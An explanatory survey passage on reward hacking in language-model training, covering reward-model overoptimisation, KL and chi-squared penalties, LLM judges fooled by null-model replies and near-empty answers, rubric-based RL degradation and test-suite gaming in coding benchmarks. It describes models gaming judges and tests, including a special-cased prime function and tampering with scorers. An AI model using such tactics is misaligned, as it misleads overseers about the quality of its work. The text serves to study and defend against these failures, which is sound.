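Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simple model in which the rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and for an answer that nobody has compared, the data gives no reason to expect anything but an average reward. Even a perfect learner can therefore do no better than find the best of the compared answers, and the highest of N normal values is on average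 at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. If only a share p of the answers suit a given prompt and the KL divergence is at most K, the gain is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

With p = 1 and a large K, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises this limit by 37%, from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest average gold score that best-of-n could reach. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, this peak score for the smallest proxy followed √(log M) closely (R² = 0.992) and √M much less closely (R² = 0.803). But log M fitted almost as well (R² = 0.990), and slightly better when the labels contained realistic noise, so the data can't separate √(log M) from log M for this proxy. The advantage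 of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies.

Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about log(pM) and say that a larger one risks overoptimisation. Their proof supports only part of this. It uses an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy further can't lower the expected true reward. The model explains why gains level off when data runs out, but the later fall in true reward must come from errors in real reward models.

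Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four ways the true reward can change as a method selects more strongly among finished answers: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They trained proxies of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. The true reward rose and then fell with some of these proxies, but with others it was best not to select at all.

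Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that best-of-n can produce only these four shapes if the true reward is bounded and non-negative, but this is too strong as stated. Suppose an answer is good if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and worthless otherwise. The chance of selecting a good answer is 40% with one draw, 61% with three, 5% with 45 and 63% with 1,000, so the curve rises, falls and rises again. The four shapes do cover every case in which the average true value changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That condition is plausible for many reward models, but a developer can't assume it holds.

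### When optimisation counts as hacking

Researchers disagree about where on such a curve reward hacking begins. Skalse and colleagues use a strict definition, under which a proxy can be hackable even if nobody exploits it, and almost every proxy is hackable when policies can be randomised.

The proof considers a case where one policy is best by both measures and another is worst by both. Mixing them in different proportions gives policies whose values run evenly from worst to best on both scales. Any other policy has the same true value as one of these mixtures and the same proxy value as a possibly different one. If the two mixtures differ, a mixture between them ranks above the policy by one measure and below it by the other, so the proxy is hackable. An unhackable proxy must therefore put every policy at the same point on both scales.

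Language models sample their answers at random, so this result applies to them. It also holds among policies with a nearly maximal proxy value. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend treating them as aids for training a policy that developers then validate separately.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) find this definition too restrictive because almost no real proxy could meet it. They instead require a proxy to correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, such as the language model before RLHF. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. In one of their simulations, a few automated cars help regulate traffic. Average speed correlates with short journey times as long as the cars drive roughly like people. But a policy trained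 to maximise average speed blocks the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps never arrive.

The definitions give different results on the illustrative curve above, with α = 1 and β = 0.2. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the proxy is hackable before anyone optimises it. Under Khalaf and colleagues' definition, hacking starts at 6.25 nats, when the true reward begins to fall. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, it starts at 25 nats, when the policy becomes worse than the one it started from. A developer who uses only Laidlaw and colleagues' definition could lose nearly all the benefit of optimisation without recording any hacking.

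### Penalties for moving away from the base policy

RLHF usually includes a penalty for KL divergence from the base policy, so the training objective is the average proxy score minus λ times the divergence. The optimal policy multiplies the base policy's probability of each answer by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With λ = 0.5, one extra point of proxy score makes an answer about 7.4 times as likely relative to the others.

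In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. It worked like early stopping, though they caution that this result may depend on the training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues found a large effect when they compared the penalty with unrestricted training. Their base policy had a true reward of 16.37, which fell to 9.16 after training without a penalty and rose to 16.81 with the best KL penalty. Most of the penalty's benefit therefore came from preventing the loss. The two results are compatible, because stopping the unrestricted run early enough might also have avoided that loss.

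Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, or χ², which is the average of P(x)/Q(x) over the new policy's outputs, minus 1. It penalises rare outputs much more heavily. For best-of-n, it equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), so going from n = 16 to n = 1,000 raises it from 7.3 to 499, whereas KL divergence only about triples. Their case for it rests on a guarantee. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy, then

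true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r,

with both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy. This holds for every true reward with that correlation, so a policy trained to maximise the right-hand side has protection against the worst of them.

The formula guarantees an improvement in the true reward only if r, the proxy's correlation with the true reward on ordinary answers, is high. Suppose the proxy scores for a prompt are normally distributed. Best-of-16 then raises the proxy score by about 1.77 standard deviations, and the guarantee requires r to be above 0.76. Best-of-1,000 raises it by 3.24 standard deviations and requires r to be above 0.99. These thresholds can't be lowered, because with any smaller correlation some possible true reward would fall. Real reward models may do much better than this worst case, but their correlation with the true reward on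 ordinary answers can't guarantee it.

In the RLHF experiment, the χ² penalty reached a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for KL. This difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL results across five training runs (0.27). The χ² runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at its best penalty strength, which a developer without access to the true reward would have to guess. These results are weak evidence that χ² leads to better answers and somewhat stronger evidence that it makes training more consistent.

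The choice of what to compare can matter more than the penalty's formula. The standard penalty compares the actions two policies would take in the same situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy saved money by giving slightly less insulin each time. Its actions stayed close to the base policy's, but patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also tried penalising differences in occupancy measure, which covers the situations a policy encounters and the actions it takes over time. With χ² divergence, this raised the true reward from −72.6 thousand for the base policy to −47.6 thousand, while penalising differences in actions alone brought no improvement. The two approaches are equivalent for a single chatbot answer but differ for agents that act over many steps.

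### Rare outputs with extreme scores

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that some policies then get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and almost no gain in true value.

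Such a policy behaves like the base policy nearly all the time and very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. If the base policy scores above t with probability 1/t², it scores above 1,000 once in a million answers. A policy that does so 1% of the time gains at least 10 points on average, at a divergence of about 0.08 nats. If it instead scores above a million once in 100,000 answers, it still gains at least 10 points, and the divergence falls to 0.00015 nats. The true value hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before.

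This strategy doesn't work when the tail is light. If the probability of a score above t is e^(−t), raising the frequency of scores above 1,000 to 1% adds about 10 nats of KL divergence, and choosing still rarer answers doesn't reduce that amount. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. They concede that errors in practice are probably not independent of true value.

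The theorem shows that harmful policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. To test whether current reward models are vulnerable, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two of them gave to random text and to ordinary model outputs. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. Because random samples rarely include the most extreme outputs, they also used the gradients of the larger reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, to search for text that it would score too highly. The best text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points.

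This is reassuring for that reward model and that search, but a stronger search might find worse outputs. A developer can also rule out this particular failure by capping the scores, but a cap doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimisation. In Wahi's example with five outputs, no proxy score exceeds 1, and best-of-n still ends up with a bad answer.

### Early stopping, ensembles and fresh judgements

Early stopping works if the developer knows where the true reward peaks, but they can't find this from the proxy score, which keeps rising. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, uses a set of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the strength of selection at which the true reward stops improving. In a test, they made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of its scores, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. This was enough to spoil best-of-50, which picks an answer from that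 range 92% of the time. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, choosing with a suitable degree of randomness gave a true reward about 10% higher than always taking the answer with the top proxy score.

The true scores have to come from people or a better model, but the same set can be used for every n. OpenAI describes an estimator that uses all subsets of the answers. Four judged answers, for example, form six possible pairs. The answer with the highest proxy score would be selected from three of those pairs, the next from two and the third from one. Weighting their true scores by 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 estimates the result of best-of-2. As with any holdout set, a team can overfit these judged answers by reusing them.

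An ensemble combines several reward models, usually by taking the average or lowest score. Averaging reduces only the errors that the models don't share. Suppose true quality and each model's error are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, and half of the error variance is common to all the models. With one model, half of any gain in score comes from higher true quality. Averaging five models raises this share to 63%, and averaging infinitely many would raise it only to 67%. If the five models shared no errors, the share would be 83%.

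Taking the lowest score means that a bad answer scores highly only if every model overrates it, but shared errors limit this method too. Suppose all five models overrate the same 0.2% of answers because they were trained on comparisons that led them to favour long answers. A batch of 1,000 answers then has an 86% chance of containing at least one of these. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, in a study that Aouad and colleagues cite, conclude in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models trained with different data or annotators should share fewer errors than copies that differ only in their random starting point, though they may still share errors that come from common human habits.

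Collecting fresh judgements deals with the problem more directly. The developer optimises for a while, asks people to compare the new outputs, retrains the reward model and continues, so the comparisons cover the kinds of answers that the policy now gives. Gao and colleagues did not test this, but they projected its effect from their formula. If each of k rounds covers an equal part of the distance d, the final gold score is βd · log k higher than with a single round. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Under these assumptions, the peak is proportional to the number of rounds, so 100 rounds would make it 100 times as high. Such growth can't continue for long, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

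New comparisons also can't correct annotators' own mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. If people judge the next round from the same camera angle, they will prefer the same trick, and the retrained reward model will reward it again.

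## Language models used as judges

Developers who can't collect enough human judgements often have a language model grade answers instead. Unlike a reward model fitted to human choices, this judge takes its grading instructions in words, so developers can change the criteria without collecting new training data. But the judge's input also includes the answer it is grading, so whoever writes the answer can include text that influences how the judge grades it.

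### How a judge grades

The judge receives fixed instructions with the question and answer filled in. In the simplest case, it scores a single answer. The MT-Bench judge, for example, scores answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10. In pairwise grading, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a GPT-4 model, and Arena-Hard-Auto does the same with 500 instructions and an older GPT-4 model. On both benchmarks, a model's score is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins.

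These benchmarks are cheap to run, and their judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) cites figures from AlpacaEval in which GPT-4 matched the majority preference of human annotators 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human annotator.

When a question has a known solution, the template can include a reference answer, and the judge outputs "yes" or "no" depending on whether the new answer matches it. A simple rule-based program making the same comparison would reject many correct answers written in a different form. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, report that a rule-based checker was right in 67% of cases on VerifyBench, a test of answer checkers, while OpenAI's o1 was right in 96%. In reinforcement learning, the judge's "yes" or "no"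 becomes a reward of 1 or 0.

For open-ended questions, the template can contain a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A rubric on treating a child's fever might give 5 points for saying when to see a doctor, 3 for the correct dose of paracetamol, and −2 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that adds the weights of the desirable criteria an answer meets to the absolute weights of the undesirable ones it avoids, then divides by the sum of all the absolute weights. An answer that meets only the first criterion and avoids aspirin scores 0.7. One that meets both desirable criteria but recommends aspirin scores 0.8. A blank answer scores 0.2 because it doesn't recommend aspirin.

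### What a judge misses in the text

A judge usually sees only the text of an answer and can't run a program, look up a source or examine a patient. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated software from 1 to 5. One program kept reserving memory without releasing it and would have crashed under sustained load. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional style, whereas a human expert gave it 1.

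The judge would make other mistakes even if it could run programs. A second program contained passwords in its code and silently discarded every error, and the judge praised this error handling as defensive. Wang and colleagues point out that when developers train a model on such verdicts, they optimise for another model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise mostly averages out over many answers, but an optimiser can exploit a bias, such as a preference for long or confident answers.

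### One reply to every question

Zheng and colleagues used a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question, to test how far a judge's score can depart from quality. They first tried persuasive replies that claimed to meet every grading criterion, but these won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. A reply that imitated the layout of the judge's template did far better, because the judge failed to distinguish the reply's invented entries from the real question and answers.

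The researchers then added a prefix and improved it by random search, keeping changes that made the judge more likely to choose the reply. For AlpacaEval, they assumed that the benchmark's own questions were secret and ran 384 search steps using ten instructions from a public dataset.

| Benchmark | Handwritten reply | With searched prefix | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled win rate) | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
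| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (mark out of 10) | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

A larger set of questions would not have prevented this attack, because the reply doesn't depend on the questions. The attack exploits the judge, unlike the boosting attack on leaderboards, which exploits a small sample.

AlpacaEval's length control adjusts for judges' preference for longer answers. Because the null model's reply was short, the adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%. Correcting for one known bias can't stop an exploit that doesn't rely on that bias.

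Two other defences failed. Zheng and colleagues optimised a reply against reworded versions of the template, to simulate a benchmark that keeps its template secret. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, the reply still had a length-controlled win rate of 92.1% on the original template. They also tried rejecting text to which a language model assigned very low probability. They set the threshold to accept every answer from the GPT-4 reference model, and the handwritten reply passed too. A check for identical replies would catch a null model, but a cheater could append the same text to ordinary answers. With Llama-3 judges, this raised GPT-3.5's win rate above 90%.

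The benchmark results apply to the templates of October 2024 and a GPT-4 judge from November 2023, so they don't show whether current versions of the benchmarks would still fail with newer judges. But the method may still work on a new judge even if a particular reply fails. With each of two Llama-3 judges, the handwritten reply won less than 3% of comparisons, but a new random search raised the win rate to about 95%.

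### Near-empty answers marked correct

A judge can be fooled even when it only has to compare an answer with a reference answer. Zhao and colleagues discovered this when a training run went wrong. They were training a model with 7 billion parameters on 30,000 questions, using a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, to compare its answers with the reference answers. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). After training, the model answered 94% of 5,000 new questions with the same two-word heading, of the kind that might introduce a solution. Almost all the other replies were similar opening phrases, and the judge marked about 90% of all the replies correct.

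The researchers then tested ten such replies, including a blank space, punctuation marks and opening phrases in several languages, on about 18,000 questions from five datasets. Any "correct" verdict was a false positive. The table gives each judge's average false positive rate and its highest rate for any one reply on any one dataset. The last column shows each judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

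| Judge | Average false positives | Highest | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
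| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people on ordinary answers almost as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted more than four times as many near-empty ones. In training, the highest acceptance rate matters more than the average, because an optimiser can exploit a single reply that works. The rates also varied by subject. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the near-empty replies on a general dataset and 28.2% on competition mathematics, while o1 accepted 17.6% on school arithmetic and 0.4% on competition mathematics.

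A blocklist of known phrases would be easy to get around. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million sentences and words for ones similar in meaning to three of the replies, then tested six of the matches. On school arithmetic, GPT-4o accepted these new replies 26% of the time on average.

### Making the judge compare

Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters showed good agreement on ordinary answers and had fairly few false positives, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more near-empty replies. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the submitted one. When they removed the question from the template, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to 0%. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, and on NaturalReasoning,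 a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Judges often need the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

Training the judge on adversarial negatives (bad answers chosen because a judge might accept them) worked better across subjects. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 step-by-step solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled them as wrong. They then trained Master-RM-7B on these fragments combined with 160,000 ordinary grading examples. Its average false-positive rate on the ten test replies was 0.1%, even though none of those replies was in the added data, and its agreement with people remained high.

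The added negatives account for only part of this improvement. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, but trained only on the 160,000 ordinary examples, had a false-positive rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B under a general template. Adding the negatives removed most of the remaining false positives. All the test replies were fixed and nearly empty, so the results don't show how well Master-RM-7B would withstand a model trained against it, which could find longer replies that exploit other weaknesses.

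Asking the same judge several times does not reliably reduce false positives. When Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Voting makes the verdict a judge already favours more likely. If a judge accepts an empty reply 80% of the time, at least three of five independent verdicts will accept it 94% of the time.

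Reasoning before the verdict can still help with ordinary answers. Over several rounds, Wahi rewrote a rubric for judging software without lasting gain, then had the judge explain its reasoning before giving a score. Exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 23 to 28 of 54 programs (42.6% to 51.9%). The sample is small, and a model had produced the reference scores for 39 of the programs. With the same instructions, the judge reached 80% agreement on the 15 programs used to tune it, compared with 51.9% on all 54.

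### Matching the judge's vocabulary

An optimiser can also exploit a judge without training a model. Wahi had one language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions of another, which looked for faulty clauses in contracts and explained what was wrong with them. A judge compared these explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimiser gave every explanation a standard introduction full of terms the judge favoured. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding faults stayed the same.

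Wahi also describes a case in which the judge marked a correct explanation as a fail because it lacked an expected phrase. Some of the increase may come from good explanations that the judge had previously marked as fails. But the score still made the system look much better when it was no more precise at finding faults. The test suites contained between 9 and 100 cases and the pass rates come from single runs, but repeating an unchanged test usually altered the result by at most one case. One case is 11 percentage points in the smallest suite, far less than the 57-point increase.

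In another of Wahi's experiments, optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi regards this as evidence that the improvement generalises. However, the held-out gain is only two cases, and the same kind of judge graded both sets, so a phrase that made the judge more likely to pass a case would have raised both rates.

### Reinforcement learning against rubrics

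A rubric replaces a vague question, such as whether medical advice is good, with several specific ones. This should leave the judge less room for bias. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions. One judge supplied the reward, and a panel of three stronger judges from different companies, which played no part in training, graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

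The researchers compared two training judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the three-member panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. At regular intervals during training, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

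The two training judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer left out, and in 29% the answer was on topic but lacked the specific point required.

On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The decline was not visible in the training reward, which kept rising almost to the end. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to detect such a decline without an extra judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without it. This likelihood stopped rising within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.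 Developers could use this measure to decide when to stop training, but not to judge whether the rubric is good.

The strong training judge followed the rubric fairly well, but the answers still got worse in ways that the rubric barely covered. In the medical experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

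A likely reason is that it is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, and only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content. Training increased the share of presence criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share they met of the criteria on errors and unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not test whether changing the weights would prevent the decline.

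Each training setup was run only once, and the independent check also uses language models as judges. These judges may share the common preference for longer answers, but that preference would have favoured the trained model, so it can't explain why they preferred the untrained one.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical consultations, at both model sizes tested and in every repeated run. Training raised coverage of the required content by 5 points, but appropriateness, measured by criteria not used in training, fell by 28 points to less than half its starting value. Two judges from different model families also compared the trained and untrained models without a rubric. One preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of comparisons, and the other preferred it in nearly all.

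### Changing the rubric

As a next step, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest revising the rubric during training to penalise new faults as they appear, but they did not test this. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. This could fix defects that people or models can identify in advance, but the model being trained may find others.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, so the model is rarely scored on the same rubric twice. If all criteria have equal weight and the number kept is constant, an answer's average reward is the same as under the full rubric, so any benefit must come from how training proceeds. The method can't supply criteria that are missing from the full rubric.

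*Rubric Dropout* compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family to detect hacking. The paper argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create a growing gap, because it only shifts the scores by a constant. This is true if the bias adds the same amount to every answer's score. But a stronger judge with a fixed bias against long answers would give lower scores as answers grew longer, even if their quality stayed the same.

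Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, divide the rubric into dimensions of quality and find that scores on some dimensions fall while the total rises. They rank answers separately within each dimension, so that a dimension with many criteria doesn't dominate. For dimensions that the rubric leaves out, they extract extra criteria from judgements of overall quality. They report more stable improvements in chat, science and medicine, but the quality of the extra criteria depends on the quality of those judgements.

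A judge can also be required to quote evidence for each criterion. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models that earned rubric credit just by claiming that their answers were correct. At one point in training, all eight answers received full marks under the original rubric in 41.2% of prompt groups, so the scores didn't distinguish between them. The revised judge gives no credit for claims of correctness alone and has to quote the passage that meets each content criterion. Quoting makes it harder to credit a statement that isn't in the answer, but it doesn't show whether the quoted statement is true.

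### Several judges and human checks

Like an ensemble of reward models, a panel of judges helps only where its members' mistakes differ. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on school mathematics problems, GPT-4o accepted a blank reply 29.0% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 57.7% and o1 8.5%. If all three had to accept a reply, a blank one would pass at most 8.5% of the time, and about 1.4% if their mistakes were independent. But weak and strong judges made similar mistakes in the rubric experiments, which suggests that assuming independence is too optimistic.

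Judges from different model families are more useful as a check. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge found a smaller loss of quality than outside judges did. On about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, it passed answers that an outside judge failed, and this share rose to nearly half after training. Growing disagreement of this kind is a warning sign even when nobody knows which judge is right. However, if developers use a panel of such judges as the reward, optimisation can find weaknesses that its members share, as Wahi warns. Mahmoud and colleagues' results don't show how much protection a panel would give in that role, because they used their panel only to evaluate the answers.

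People can measure a judge's errors by grading a random sample of the answers it judged. Suppose a judge passes 80% of a model's answers, and people check 200 of those passes at random and reject 30%. Then about 56% of all answers are passes that people would confirm, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The answers must come from the optimised model. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B would have passed a check on ordinary answers, even though it accepted most near-empty replies.

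Reading a few answers from Zhao and colleagues' failed training run would have revealed the problem. But if an exploit appears in only 1% of answers, people must read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. People can also miss a false claim in a fluent answer, so graders need time and expertise to check the facts. The rubric studies used other language models for their independent checks, so they don't show how much human re-grading would reduce hacking during training.

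## Unit tests as reward and score for coding systems

A unit test runs part of a program with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Developers use unit tests to train coding systems and to rank them. But a test suite, the collection of tests for a program, samples only a few of the inputs the program must handle. For example, a function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs (about 3 × 10^38), too many to test.

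### How a test suite grades a program

According to *Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025), HumanEval, an early OpenAI benchmark, has 164 short programming tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. SWE-bench, published in 2023, takes each task from a real issue (a bug report or change request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The system gets the issue and the code as it was before the developers resolved the issue, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code).

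The benchmark then runs two groups of tests that the system hasn't seen. One group failed on the old code and should pass once the patch resolves the issue. The other group passed on the old code and should still pass, which guards against new faults. A patch scores only if it passes every test. The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own solution, known as the gold patch.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that OpenAI chose in 2024, after three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks in several programming languages.

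In reinforcement learning for code, the test result becomes the reward. In the simplest version, a program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) attributes the popularity of this approach mainly to unit tests being deterministic and easy to run in large numbers. But a wrong program that passes every test earns the same reward as a correct one, so training favours whichever the model finds more easily.

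### Passing without a correct program

Suppose the task is to write a function that tells whether a whole number is prime, and the model can see three tests. The function below them passes all three:

```python
assert is_prime(7) == True
assert is_prime(9) == False
assert is_prime(11) == True

def is_prime(n):
    return n in (7, 11)
```

This is special-casing. The function contains the answers to the tests and gives the wrong answer for every other prime.

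A wrong program can also pass tests that its author has never seen. A programmer who believes that primes are the odd numbers not divisible by 3 might write `return n % 2 == 1 and n % 3 != 0`. This function counts 25 as prime and 2 as not prime, but the same three tests are too weak to catch the honest mistake. From 1 to 1,000, it is wrong about 169 numbers and the special-cased function is wrong about 166, so a count of errors wouldn't show which programmer had cheated.

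A model can also tamper with the scorer, and adding more tests doesn't prevent this. In Python, for example, a function can return an object that compares as equal to anything. A model with access to the right files can rewrite the tests or read the expected answers in the scorer's code.

### Recounting the passes

The simplest way to find out how many wrong programs pass a test suite is to add tests and count how many passing programs now fail. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) did this for HumanEval, using automatically generated inputs. The extended version, HumanEval+, has about 80 times as many tests and exposed a significant amount of wrong code that had passed before. A version 47 times smaller than HumanEval+ was about as effective. It has fewer than twice as many tests as the original HumanEval, so most of the benefit came from choosing better tests.

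*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that patches could pass all the developers' tests and still be wrong. Of the patches that were certainly incorrect, 36.4% were wrong because they made additional changes to the program's behaviour.

One SWE-bench task concerns a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, some of which may be missing. The developers' test had missing values in both x and y. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write another test in which only x had missing values. A patch that had passed the original test failed this one because it removed missing values from x and y separately, then stopped with an error when the two lists had different lengths.

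Yu and colleagues found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks, 92 were wrong. The program that extracts results from the test logs also had faults that affected the records of more than half the tasks. In one case, it misread a descriptive comment as a test name. Using new tests and a corrected program, they identified 169 wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified had counted as passes.

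*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a more aggressive search and found far more. It first had a language model write new tests and extend them to lines of code that no test had run. The model then wrote "mutants", plausible but wrong versions of the gold patch that still passed, and added tests to reject them. The initial new tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 tasks. Covering the missed lines raised this only to 198 tasks, but the tests written to reject mutants raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line and still miss the error if it doesn't check a result that the error affects. The three prime-number tests, for example, run every line of the honest but wrong function.

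The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked systems. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified, so harder tasks don't necessarily have stronger tests.

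These figures depend partly on what counts as a requirement. In 53 tasks, the new tests checked for details specific to the gold patch, and Yu and colleagues corrected those tests by hand. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests would still have rejected 1,683 patches, or 15% of the total. Some of the remaining requirements are debatable. In one task, 25 patches failed because they didn't convert a database password to text, which matters only if someone supplies a number as the password. The gold patch makes this conversion, but the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention it.

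Human reviewers provide a more independent check because they can reject a patch for reasons that nobody has turned into a test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they would have accepted 68% of the human ones. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the models' test-passing patches.

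Some rejections concerned only code quality, so the result does not estimate how many patches were wrong. The models also had only one attempt, while human contributors can revise their work after a review. METR therefore treats the result as a warning against reading a benchmark score as the share of real issues a system can resolve, not as evidence of a fixed limit on what the models can do.

### Tests that contradict the task

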